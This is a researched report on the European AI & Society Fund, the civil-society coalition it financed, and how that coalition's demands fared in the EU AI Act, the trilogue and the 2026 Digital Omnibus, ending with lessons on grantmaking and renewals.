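# The European AI & Society Fund and civil-society advocacy on the EU AI Act

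## What is the Fund, and what did it pay for?

The European AI & Society Fund is a grantmaker in Brussels that pays non-profit organisations to work on artificial intelligence policy in Europe. It is a pooled fund, in which several philanthropic foundations combine their money, agree on one strategy and share a small staff to run the grants. It was called the European AI Fund until early 2023. Its first large round of grants started in April 2021, the same month the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act. Over the next three years, many of its grantees tried to change that law before it passed.

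### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act is an EU regulation that sorts AI systems by how people use them, imposing duties on the riskier uses and banning a few. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. It then needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' governments. By the time Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, there were more than 3,000 amendments, according to the Fund's director, Catherine Miller, in the Mott Foundation's *European AI Fund aims to help shape the future of artificial intelligence*. Parliament, Council and Commission then settled the final text in a closed negotiation called the trilogue, reaching a deal in December 2023. The Act came into force in August 2024. In autumn 2025 the Commission reopened it with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

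Several terms from the Act recur in the campaigning around it. The *provider* of an AI system develops it or puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the body that uses it, such as an employer or a police force. A *high-risk system* is one used for a purpose listed in the Act, such as hiring or education, and is subject to extra requirements. A *fundamental rights impact assessment* is a deployer's written assessment of how a high-risk system may affect people's rights. *Remote biometric identification* means identifying people at a distance by their face or body, either live or from recordings. *General-purpose AI* covers models without a single intended purpose, such as those behind chatbots.

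### Who set it up, who pays and who decides

The idea for the Fund dates to 2019, when a group of funders met at Mozilla's Berlin office. They wanted public-interest groups, not only big technology companies, to have a real say in European AI policy, according to Mozilla's *Launching the European AI Fund*. Seven foundations launched the Fund in September 2020: the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, the King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate, Mozilla, the Oak Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Stiftung Mercator. The first co-chairs, Mark Surman of Mozilla and Swee Leng Harris of Luminate, complained in the launch announcement (European AI Fund, 2020) that "the voice of civil society often gets lost" in debates over AI rules. Civil society here means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, patients' associations and trade unions.

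An individual foundation's contribution could be fairly modest. The Mott Foundation gave $250,000 for the two and a half years from July 2020, according to its *European AI Fund* grant record. The Fund had ten partners by the summer of 2021 and 13 at the end of 2023, after two joined and two left that year.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2023* lists €1.85 million in new contributions for that year, on top of €2.17 million carried over from 2022. The Open Society Foundations paid the most, about €415,000. Together with three other US-based foundations, MacArthur, Ford and Mott, they supplied about half of the year's new money. That share may not be typical of other years, because partners pay on different schedules and several, including Luminate and Mozilla, had no payment due in 2023.

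The foundations also govern the Fund through a Steering Committee of their representatives, which elects two co-chairs. In the first open call, a committee of donors chose the grantees after five outside experts had commented on the full applications. Staff had little discretion at the start. Under the rules in the European AI Fund's *Annual Report August 2020* (2021), the director and programme manager could approve grants of up to €10,000 to existing grantees, and the co-chairs decided on larger ones. The growth strategy of the same year allowed for companies to join as well as foundations, but excluded any company whose activities a grantee was investigating or fighting in court. The Fund also decided that it would bring people together and speak as an expert, but leave advocacy to its grantees.

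The Fund's host is the Network of European Foundations (NEF), an association that runs several such joint projects on subjects from migration to gender equality. NEF handles the legal, financial, personnel and administrative work, according to its *Our Purpose & Operating Model*, and carries the legal responsibility. In 2023 the Fund paid NEF €40,000 towards its costs.

### The grants

The first open call aimed to help groups that understood AI build their capacity for policy work, and to help groups that knew how to lobby but were new to AI learn enough to join the debate. The Fund had planned to spend €1 million but raised this to €1.55 million, citing the urgency of the work. Sixteen organisations received between €50,000 and €130,000 each, for 12 to 18 months from April 2021, and many used the money to hire staff. In a separate, invitation-only round, the Fund paid for six smaller research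 projects on technology in the pandemic, at up to €45,000 each.

Most grantees were either technology and digital-rights groups or organisations representing people affected by AI systems. The first group had been arguing about surveillance and data protection for years and included Access Now, the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, the Polish watchdog Panoptykon and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network that then had 44 members. The second included the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM), the European Patients' Forum, the European Network Against Racism (ENAR) and a sex workers' network now called the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance. The European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People joined them in 2022. A few grantees fit neither group well. ANEC represents consumers in the bodies that write technical standards, and Friends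 of the Earth Europe shared a grant with two partners to help food producers take part in debates about farm data.

PICUM is an example of what the Fund hoped to get from the mixture. Its deputy director, Alyna Smith, told the Mott Foundation that four or five years earlier the organisation had not worked on digital rights at all. PICUM and EDRi began by mapping where authorities used AI on migrants, and found software that checked whether a person's dialect matched the region they said they came from. Their collaboration grew into a wider coalition on the AI Act. EDRi and Access Now coordinated the coalition, and its inner circle was called the AI core group. The coalition's membership only partly overlapped with the Fund's grantees, since some members had no money from the Fund and some grantees worked mostly on other matters.

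The original 18-month grants, which began in April 2021, were too short for the law they were meant to influence. They were due to end in October 2022, eight months before Parliament adopted its position. In its first annual report, the Fund acknowledged that the AI Act would take more than 18 months to finish and that short grants made it hard for organisations to attract and keep qualified people. It then extended most of the sixteen grants to June 2024, a few weeks before the Act came into force. EDRi's grant grew from €120,000 to €284,000, and Access Now's from €100,000 to about €243,000. The sixteen grants listed in the 2023 annual report add up to about €3.47 million, more than twice the original sum.

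A second open call brought in 14 more organisations in November 2022, each with two years of funding. Their grants ranged from €42,600 for the European Council of Autistic People to €250,000 for Systemic Justice in the Netherlands, and totalled about €1.9 million. More of this group worked at national level, in countries including Slovenia, Greece and Spain. In *What we've learned from the 2022 Open Call*, Miller described a shift among applicants from drafting law in Brussels towards getting rules enforced at home, through investigations, technical audits and court cases. The Fund offered core funding in this round, which supports an organisation's general policy capacity rather than one project with fixed outputs.

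The accounts do not divide the money by law, so the best available way to estimate how much went into the AI Act is to add up everything received by grantees that worked on it. Six grantees from the 2021 round make a reasonable sample.

| Grantee | What it is | Total grant, from April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | Research and campaign group on automated decisions | €293,338 |
| EDRi | Network of digital-rights organisations | €284,000 |
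| PICUM | Network for undocumented migrants' rights | €270,000 |
| Access Now | International digital-rights organisation | €242,989 |
| ANEC | Consumer representative in standard-setting | €156,773 |
| Panoptykon | Polish surveillance watchdog | €135,166 |
| **Together** | | **€1,382,266** |

The six grants total about €1.38 million over some 39 months (ANEC's ran one month longer), an average of €71,000 a year for each organisation. For scale, ENAR used its €120,000 to recruit one person to work on AI and racism. The European AI & Society Fund estimated industry lobbying in Brussels at €113 million a year. That figure would cover far more than one law, but the six grants are tiny by comparison even after a generous discount for this.

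The €1.38 million is an upper limit on what the Fund spent on AI Act work by these six, because the grants also covered other work. AlgorithmWatch helped coordinate civil society's input to a separate AI treaty at the Council of Europe, a human-rights body outside the EU. PICUM worked on technology in the workplaces of undocumented migrants and contributed to the work of the European Labour Authority. EDRi's original plan included opposing the expansion of police and migration databases. The figure is too low as an estimate of the Fund's total spending on the Act, because ENAR, the disability organisations and others also worked on it. It also excludes what the six raised from other funders.

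In 2023, the year of the Parliament vote and the trilogue, the Fund spent €2.35 million. Grants made up €1.86 million (79%). Staff and coordination cost about €324,000 (14%), mostly for the salaries of a director and two managers, and the remaining €161,000 (7%) paid for events, training, research and communications. The Fund had budgeted €3.18 million. It spent less mainly because some grantees were slow to request their instalments, and it carried that money into 2024.

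### Support beyond grants

When the Fund asked its first grantees what they needed besides money, the most common answer was contact with computer scientists and AI experts. Almost all of them also wanted to learn from one another. These conversations led to a programme called Funding+, which began in 2021 with learning grants of up to €5,000 per organisation. Grantees could spend the grants on any training they thought useful, or pool them to organise something together.

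By 2023 the European AI & Society Fund was offering grantees much more support. Policy-skills sessions explained how a trilogue works and what positions the technology industry was taking. The Fund found that these sessions were most useful to organisations that had never lobbied the EU. Outside speakers taught the technical basics of AI so that groups such as those representing patients or migrants could discuss it competently with officials. Thirty-five people took a course on running an organisation, called From Activist to Manager. All this took up grantees' time, and the Fund admitted that some might feel obliged to attend an event because their funder was hosting it.

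Some of the support directly funded the campaign on the Act. EDRi used a learning grant to write a messaging guide about the Act. The extension of EDRi's main grant let the network pass money to members and partners in the coalition, so the Fund's money could reach groups that had never won a grant of their own. The Fund separately paid the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe €40,000 to arrange meetings between civil society and the governments negotiating in the Council.

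### The Fund today

The Fund has grown considerably since the Act passed. NEF's *State of Play* (2025) puts its 2025 budget at €4.5 million and lists Luminate and Stiftung Mercator as co-chairs. The Fund had 17 funding partners that year and supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows across 27 countries, according to its *Annual report 2025*. More than half of those it supported were social and environmental justice organisations.

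In 2026 the European AI & Society Fund announced that 18 partners had committed €10 million within 18 months. The announcement, *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, gives total awards since 2020 as €13.6 million, from 20 funders. An older version of the Fund's *About Us* page gave a higher figure, €14.5 million "distributed", with fewer partners. The Fund now uses the lower figure. It has not explained the gap, but it may have counted differently, for instance by including spending other than grants.

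## What did the coalition win, and what did it lose?

The coalition got most of what it wanted into Parliament's position of June 2023, then lost a good part of it in the trilogue six months later. What remained still went well beyond the Commission's 2021 proposal. The final Act includes rights impact assessments, a right to complain and a partial ban on emotion recognition, but it restricts police, border authorities and security services much less than the coalition wanted. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus delayed many of the duties that had stayed in the text.

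### From demands to law

Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. EDRi called it "in many ways a win for fundamental rights" in a statement carried by EUbusiness (2023). In October, the European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) listed "tangible victories". The trilogue was still under way, so the list covers what Parliament adopted. Several items never became law.

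The coalition assessed the final text against its own demands in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), written by eleven people from nine organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. It is a harsh campaigning document, but it covers the law provision by provision and includes the coalition's gains.

| Subject | What the coalition asked for | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
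|---|---|---|---|
| Live remote biometric identification | Full ban in public spaces | Full ban in public spaces | Ban on police use, with three exceptions |
| Retrospective remote biometric identification | Full ban | Ban, except to prosecute serious crimes with a court's permission | No ban, some safeguards |
| Emotion recognition | Full ban | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
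| Predictive policing | Full ban | Ban on systems using profiling, location or past offences | Ban on predictions about individuals based solely on profiling or personality |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Duty to assess and prevent harm, and to consult affected people | Duty on all deployers of high-risk systems | Duty mainly on public bodies and public services; no duty to consult |
| Public database | Entries from deployers as well as providers | Entries on public authorities' use of high-risk AI | Entries from public authorities, but a non-public section for police and migration; no entries from private deployers |
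| Complaints and explanations | A full section of rights for affected people | Right to complain and to an explanation | Both rights, but no right for public-interest groups to complain |
| Migration and borders | Bans on the most harmful uses | Few bans, but more systems on the high-risk list | Forecasting tools off the list; EU migration databases exempt until 2030 |
| General-purpose AI | Far-reaching duties along the supply chain | Included, with duties on developers | Transparency duties, stricter for the largest models |

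The coalition's heaviest loss was probably on retrospective identification. Parliament would have allowed it only for prosecuting serious crimes and with judicial authorisation (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). The final Act allows it, and the coalition read one of the safeguards as letting police search on mere suspicion of any crime, a lower threshold than existing data-protection law sets. The coalition cared as much about recordings as about live cameras because, as Daniel Leufer of Access Now explained, a live system can spot someone in a train station now, while a retrospective one can show that the same person went to the station, a bank and a supermarket yesterday. His explanation appears in *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, a round-up of reactions that the European AI & Society Fund updated from December 2023 into January.

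SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* lists location-based predictive policing among the systems Parliament wanted to ban. The final text, which INNOQ reproduces, covers only predictions about a person "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. The word "solely" arguably exempts a system that also uses an arrest record. The ban arguably also excludes systems that predict where crime will happen, which police forces across Europe already use, as the campaign group Fair Trials pointed out.

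The impact assessments were a real gain, but the final requirement is much weaker than Parliament's version. Parliament would have required them from every deployer of a high-risk system, public or private, according to *Big win for fundamental rights* by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a coalition member. The final duty falls mainly on public bodies and companies providing public services, plus lenders and some insurers. They must list the risks and say what they will do if harm occurs. The Act does not explicitly require them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, or to prevent it. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers also removed a requirement to involve affected people and civil society.

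The coalition fared badly on migration from the start. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* criticised even the June 2023 text for not banning uses of AI in migration, although Parliament's ban on emotion recognition extended to borders. The coalition also feared that governments would use tools that predict migration movements to stop people from reaching Europe. Parliament added these tools to the high-risk list, but the final list leaves them out.

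The coalition also lost on two questions about the scope of the whole Act. The Act exempts any system developed or used solely for national security, whether a public authority or a private company runs it, while Parliament's text had exempted only military systems. It also lets EU companies export systems that are banned in the EU, such as those for social scoring, although Parliament had voted to prohibit this.

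The coalition won more on accessibility and energy. High-risk systems must meet accessibility requirements for disabled people, though the coalition wanted this for all AI systems. The Commission's first draft contained nothing on AI's environmental impact. The final Act requires developers of large general-purpose models to document their energy consumption, but it does not cover water use or mining. AlgorithmWatch had pressed for environmental rules when few other groups made them a priority.

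### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software guesses how people feel from their face, voice or body. Technology companies defended it partly by claiming that it helped autistic people. Access Now and EDRi asked the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People about this claim. Both doubted that autistic people needed the technology or that it could work, and the coalition used their objections to argue for a full ban.

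Parliament agreed to ban emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and education. During the trilogue, member states pressed for police and migration authorities to keep the technology, and negotiators exempted both, according to Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions*. The coalition took this as a sign that the EU was willing to test the most intrusive systems on the people with the least protection.

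The remaining ban exempts systems used for "medical or safety reasons", according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. Access Now worried about the word "safety". Companies already sell "aggression detection" systems that rate images of Black men as more aggressive than images of white men, and a school could install one as a safety measure.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition among the high-risk uses, so police and border authorities may use it if they and the provider meet extra requirements, which do not start until December 2027. For now, the Act stops employers from using software to read workers' moods but places no comparable limit on border guards interviewing asylum seekers, although data-protection law still applies to both.

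### The risk filter

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, so it matters a great deal who decides which systems are high-risk. The Commission's proposal fixed this in the law itself, by classifying every system for a use listed in Annex III as high-risk.

The final Act lets providers make the first judgement that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the proposal, a program that converts job applications into a standard format would have faced the full set of duties because it is used in recruitment. Now the provider can document why the program poses no significant risk, register it and avoid the other duties. Providers cannot do this for systems that profile people, which always count as high-risk.

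The coalition's scorecard blamed "heavy industry lobbying". Access Now also blamed governments, saying that they and industry had grown nervous as the list of high-risk uses got longer. The filter went through despite a letter from the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and a critical opinion from Parliament's Legal Service. Lobbying is a plausible explanation but may be incomplete, since many in Parliament also wanted to narrow the high-risk category. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that classification was important in Parliament's internal negotiations and that Parliament's text focused on systems that can "seriously undermine" health, safety or fundamental rights.

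The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe suggested that a provider should have to submit a fundamental rights impact assessment to prove that its system was not high-risk. The Act requires only that the provider document its reasoning before selling the system and enter the system in the public database. The coalition found that providers selling to police and migration authorities did not have to explain themselves publicly.

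### Victory or failure?

The Fund wrote of "significant victories" in its 2023 annual report and said in its December round-up that "much was achieved for people and society". The round-up also quotes Ella Jakubowska of EDRi, one of the Fund's largest grantees, who found it hard to be excited about a law that had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition".

Both views are defensible because they use different baselines. The final Act added bans, impact assessments, deployer registration and rights for affected people to the Commission's 2021 proposal, but it fell well short of what the coalition asked for and of what Parliament adopted. A funder reporting on its grants also has reason to stress the gains, while campaigners preparing for the next fight have reason to stress the losses.

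The Act does restrict facial recognition, the subject of Jakubowska's complaint. Police may use it live in public places only to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Thierry Breton, the responsible commissioner, called this "a full ban…with only three exceptions". Police also need a national law allowing such use, so the Act authorises nothing by itself. But it sets out for governments which uses EU law will accept, and Access Now called it a "guidebook".

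The ban is of little use unless it is enforced, as events in Hungary soon showed. In March 2025, a month after the ban took effect, Hungary changed its law to allow live facial recognition against protesters, including people attending Budapest Pride, and for minor offences. In *One year of the AI Act*, EDRi argued that this broke the EU rules and criticised EU lawmakers for not intervening. Rodelli and Chander (2025), in *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality*, blamed the Act itself and wrote that European legislators had "ratified" such abuses. Both are prominent members of the coalition. EDRi's reading seems more accurate in this case, since minor offences fall well short of the serious crimes in the Act's exceptions.

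### The case for the exceptions

Governments wanted the police exceptions so they could fight serious crime. Supporters of retrospective identification argued that the delay between recording and search reduces the harm, and that they had added safeguards.

Governments argued that an EU regulation should not reach national security, because the EU treaties leave it to member states. The coalition replied that this can justify individual exceptions but not a blanket one, and that a government should have to show in each case that the threat is real and serious enough, as the EU's Court of Justice has required. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans moved some way towards the coalition's position. EDRi credited them with closing a loophole that would have let governments rely on vague security claims, though guidelines are easier to change than the law.

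Companies mostly argued about cost and delay. Medical technology firms said the Act could hold up lifesaving products, a claim that the grantee Health Action International publicly disputed. After the December deal, the French government said it would keep working to ensure the final text preserved "the capacity for innovation". Some criticism of this kind comes from outside industry. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a post on a constitutional-law blog, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

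### What survives the Digital Omnibus

The argument about burdens became much stronger just before the high-risk duties were due to start. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which would give providers and deployers of systems that analyse CVs, evaluate exams or assess loan applications more than a year's extra time (Euronews, 2025). ARTICLE 19 and more than 40 other groups objected that the proposal would weaken safeguards and that the Commission had skipped the usual impact assessment and public consultation, according to Digital Watch's *Civil society urges stronger EU AI Act protections*.

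Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June. It became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* and came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

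The delay was partly practical, because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Many countries were also late in setting up their supervisory authorities. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* statement added a political reason, presenting the law as a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

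The coalition's main gains now stand as follows.

| Gain | What the Omnibus changed | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Partial bans on live facial recognition, emotion recognition and predictive policing | Nothing | Since February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose AI, including energy documentation | Nothing of substance | Since August 2025 |
| Right to complain | Nothing | Since August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | Nothing directly | In practice, from December 2027 |
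| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Deployers may reuse parts of their data-protection assessments | From December 2027 |
| Accessibility of high-risk systems | Date only | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Public database of high-risk systems | Nothing directly | In practice, from December 2027 |
| Registration of systems that providers exempt themselves | Kept, with less information | In practice, from December 2027 |

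The right to an explanation and the registration duties kept their original start date of August 2026. But both depend on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which do not apply to the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Until then, the right and the duties cover almost no systems.

The change to registration affects the public's main check on the risk filter. Providers that exempt their own systems originally had to publish a short summary of their grounds, but the Omnibus removed that requirement. They must still state which legal condition they rely on, and regulators can request the full assessment, but journalists and campaigners will not see the reasoning. Lawmakers called the lighter form more proportionate, while describing registration as "crucial" for public accountability.

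The delay could also have effects long after 2027. The high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless a system's design later changes significantly. The Omnibus confirms that this exemption covers new copies of an existing model. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, so people assessed by private employers and lenders may wait longest for protection.

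The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one area by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Glitch, a grantee that campaigns against online abuse, had warned in December 2023 that labelling deepfakes would do little for women who appear in fake pornography. Lawmakers acted after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

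## How much of the result can be credited to the coalition and to the Fund's money?

The Fund can be credited with a provision of the AI Act only if the coalition changed the law and the Fund's grants made the coalition's work possible. The first could be true without the second if EDRi and Access Now would have run much the same campaign with other funding. There is reasonable evidence that the coalition influenced parts of Parliament's text, but much less that it influenced the governments in the Council. The case that the Fund's grants made a difference is strongest for groups that had never worked on AI before.

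### The 2023 impact report

Most of the evidence comes from the impact report that the European AI & Society Fund published in October 2023. In April of that year, sixteen first-round grantees reported on their own work, and the Fund combined their accounts in the report. Parliament voted in June, so the Fund could compare the grantees' demands with the text Parliament adopted. The Fund also commissioned a separate study of how to put the Act into practice, which it published that autumn (European AI & Society Fund, 2023). The researchers warned that civil society would have to stay active during the trilogue to stop negotiators from weakening what it had won.

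The Fund judged its grantees by four indicators: whether they understood AI and brought evidence from affected communities into the debate, whether they had the skills for policy work, whether they formed coalitions, and whether they had good contacts with policymakers, who recognised their expertise and adopted their recommendations. Only the adoption of recommendations concerns the content of the law, so an organisation could improve on everything else without changing the law.

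The report also lists twelve grantee demands that Parliament adopted. It names the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) as an advocate for four of them, including remote investigation powers for regulators and rules on general-purpose AI. But a match between a demand and a vote shows only that the campaigners and the MEPs agreed. The MEPs may have already held that view or heard it from someone else.

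Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the Act, is the closest the report comes to an outside witness. According to the Fund, he acknowledged at public events that campaigns by EDRi and Access Now had helped bring facial recognition into the negotiations. The Fund went further, writing that this "resulted in" Parliament's vote for a ban.

The grantees and the Fund both had some reason to judge the results generously. The grantees were reporting to a funder, and the Fund was raising money and presented the results as a sign of what "sustained and increased resourcing" could achieve. Still, the grantees also reported failures. They had not won an outright ban on harmful uses of AI against migrants, and they found the Council opaque and hard to reach.

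### How the coalition worked

Daniel Leufer of Access Now described the coalition's origins in *The EU AI Act Part 1*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot recorded in February 2024. The Commission's draft touched so many subjects, from migration to disability, that Access Now and EDRi feared each group would lobby on its own issue and the recommendations would be fragmented. So they put a great deal of work into getting specialists to agree on common positions.

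The coalition set out its demands in a joint statement in November 2021, then took them to whichever institution was deciding next. In 2022, while Czechia chaired the Council, its members wrote to ministers (AlgorithmWatch, *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*). Before Spain took over the chair in July 2023, campaigners sent it the requests in Statewatch's *Open letter to the Spanish Presidency*. As the trilogue began, 150 organisations backed the appeal in EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023).

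EDRi told the Fund that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements". EDRi helped run the coalition, so its judgement isn't neutral. But all the grantees that had lobbied on the Act told the Fund that coordination had been instrumental.

The best account of the coalition changing minds is about emotion recognition, which the industry claimed helped autistic people. Leufer recalled that policymakers kept repeating this claim to Access Now. After autistic people's representatives rejected the claim, they helped the coalition strengthen its position, which the coalition then presented to policymakers, including at a hearing held by one of Parliament's political groups. Leufer said that the group "completely came around" and that the claim stopped coming up.

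This is better evidence than a matched demand because a specific objection was followed by an answer and then a change, but it is still one campaigner's recollection. Leufer also credited earlier work by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the researcher Os Keyes. The governments in the trilogue still let police and border authorities use the technology.

The #ProtectNotSurveil campaign used a similar approach on migration. EDRi, PICUM, Access Now and the Refugee Law Lab coordinated it, and 200 organisations and academics joined their call for the Act to protect people on the move. The Fund called the additions to Parliament's high-risk list "a particular achievement" of this collaboration. One of those additions, which covered tools that forecast migration, was dropped in the trilogue.

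ICCL's most convincing success was outside the Act's text. The Commission had to ask Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for companies, and ICCL found errors in the request. The Commission corrected the errors, which could have led to standards that allowed the wrong measures of a system's performance. According to the Fund, no other organisation had spotted the problem, which rules out most other explanations for the correction. The case also supports giving the Fund's money some credit, since ICCL had hired a technology fellow during its grant to give legislators expertise they could otherwise get only from industry.

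### The roundtable with governments

The Fund directly supported advocacy to the Council with a €40,000 grant to the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe). In its annual report for 2023, the Fund described the result as a "well-received roundtable", hosted by the Spanish presidency, where civil society groups could argue their case to governments in person.

Such access was valuable, but it is hard to find a provision that the roundtable changed. The obvious candidate is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Council eventually accepted in a weaker form. But in a document dated 10 July 2023, ten days into its term, Spain's Council presidency was already asking governments whether they could be flexible on the assessment, according to Agence Europe's *Under 'AI Act', Council of the EU could accept European Parliament's request*. The roundtable may have helped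 to keep the assessment under consideration or improve its wording. Governments held firm on police and migration, the issues that mattered most to the coalition.

The meetings did last, and the Fund later gave CDT Europe another €30,000 to continue them while the Act was being put into practice, according to the Fund's announcement *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart*. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, took part in one in September 2025.

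### The bans came before the grants

The boldest claim about the coalition's influence concerns the Commission's original proposal. The EDRi network reported in its 2021 *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses* that several Commission staff had said, publicly and privately, that the Act's list of prohibitions would not exist without civil-society campaigning. A member of the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's digital chief, said of non-profit groups' influence, "I would not have imagined this a year ago."

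EDRi did not name these officials, but it had other evidence. The Commission's 2020 White Paper, a discussion document, sorted AI by risk and contained no prohibitions, but the 2021 proposal included some. Between the two, EDRi and its partners had mobilised more than 60 human rights organisations to demand "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the law should forbid. EDRi also found some of its phrases in the proposal, although wording about "historical patterns of discrimination" is common enough that the Commission could have taken it from elsewhere. Access Now had asked for a public register of AI systems, and the proposal included a database of high-risk ones.

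I<br>

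## What did the Fund learn about funding this work, and what did it change?

The sixteen grantees that reported on their work in April 2023 also told the Fund what had made it difficult. They found lawmaking "long, unpredictable and tedious", according to the Fund's impact report that October. Panoptykon's policy experts had to spend more time on legislation than they had planned. A few organisations found that answering industry lobbying, which they could not schedule, disrupted their planned work. They also had little access to the Council.

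Most grantees thought coalitions were effective, but building one across different movements also took time and money that a grant for an organisation's own project may not cover. EDRi wanted more time to plan advocacy with other groups. Friends of the Earth Europe, which worked on farming, struggled to find anyone in the cohort to collaborate with.

The Fund took some responsibility for weak communications by the organisations it funded. It had prioritised policy and advocacy in its grants, so they had put less effort into reaching the public.

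Grantees worried most about what would happen when the money ran out. Access Now said its years of building expertise were why policymakers now consulted it. Newcomers had hired staff and made contacts but did not know whether they could keep them. Older organisations feared for their own survival as more groups entered the field. One grantee received only half of what it requested and had to cut its plans significantly. But grantees praised the Fund for its light paperwork and for letting them change plans when the politics changed.

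### Far more applicants than money

The Fund's open calls show how many organisations wanted this kind of support.

| Open call | Applications | Grants | Share funded | Money awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and advocacy, 2022 | 143 | 14 | 9.8% | About €1.9 million |
| Small "Ecosystem Grants", 2023 | 159 | 7 | 4.4% | About €200,000 |
| AI accountability, 2025 | 325 | 15 | 4.6% | €2 million |

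In its 2023 open call, the Fund offered grants of €30,000 and set three cut-off dates, expecting organisations to apply as needs arose. Instead, 159 applied in under two months, and the first round used up the whole budget. The small team had promised decisions within a month, so it could send rejected applicants only generic feedback. The Fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* (2023) also notes that giving away €200,000 takes about as much work as giving away €2 million if the number of applications is the same.

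These figures somewhat overstate the demand for the work the Fund supports. Few foundations hold open calls, so organisations rush to apply when one appears, and many of the 2023 applicants wanted to use AI in their own work, which the Fund does not pay for. Even so, the Fund thought it could have supported at least three times as many applicants with a bigger budget. In 2025 applicants requested €46 million, which was 23 times what was available and more than four times the €10 million the Fund later raised over 18 months.

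The Fund was slow to change how it ran its calls. In 2024 it again accepted applications on a rolling basis, for grants to help put the AI Act into practice. By 2026 it had a better process. The European AI & Society Fund's *Building Narrative Power* (2026) tells applicants that the Fund will support at most 15 projects and that the previous call drew 325 applications. Only about 25 applicants have to write a detailed proposal and supply their accounts. This doesn't improve anyone's chances of a grant, but it wastes much less of the unsuccessful applicants' time.

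### Choosing whom to keep

In 2024 the Fund had enough money to renew about two-thirds of its existing grantees and had to decide which ones. It found plenty of advice on good grantmaking but nothing specifically on renewals, so it designed a process with two advisers from Modern Grantmaking, Tom Steinberg and Gemma Bull.

Staff first scored each application against five criteria, which they had shared with the grantees. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *What we learned from our renewals process*, the two criteria with the most weight, five each, were the organisation's likely impact on the future of AI in Europe and whether it had a strategic or unique role among the groups working on AI. Its achievements so far, given its starting point and grant size, had a weight of four, as did whether it contributed to the wider community. Financial need had a weight of three.

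Past achievement made up only four of the 21 weighting points, while the two criteria about an organisation's place in the community made up nine. This fits the Fund's aim of supporting a whole field. It also made renewals depend less on claims of policy success, which are hard to verify. But an organisation could score well partly by being the only one of its kind.

Staff then checked that the group as a whole covered a range of expertise and countries, and that it included organisations that the Fund's partner foundations would probably not support directly at that time. This last check makes sense for a pooled fund, because its money makes more difference to an organisation that has no other source of funding.

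The budgets caused the most trouble. The Fund had offered pro-rata increases of up to 30%, and almost everyone requested the maximum. It then had to choose between funding fewer organisations and giving each one less, and it settled on 15%. It concluded that it should have named the amount it could afford. Grantees had also calculated their amounts in different ways, which required a lot of follow-up.

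The Fund renewed funding for 21 organisations until December 2025. Eighteen shared €1.89 million to maintain their general capacity, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* (2024). The other three, Foxglove, ICCL and the German legal group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, received €370,000 to work on enforcing European law.

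### From passing the law to enforcing it

The Fund began preparing for enforcement before the Act's text was final. It commissioned two reports on what civil society would need. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, wrote the first, *Making the AI Act work* (2023). The report's main advice was to keep funding work on the Act until at least 2026 and not to move on once the law had passed.

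The Center expected groups to need policy, campaigning and research skills during the trilogue, then more technical expertise while officials worked out the details, and finally lawyers who could bring cases. It advised funders to let the organisations closest to the politics decide what to prioritise.

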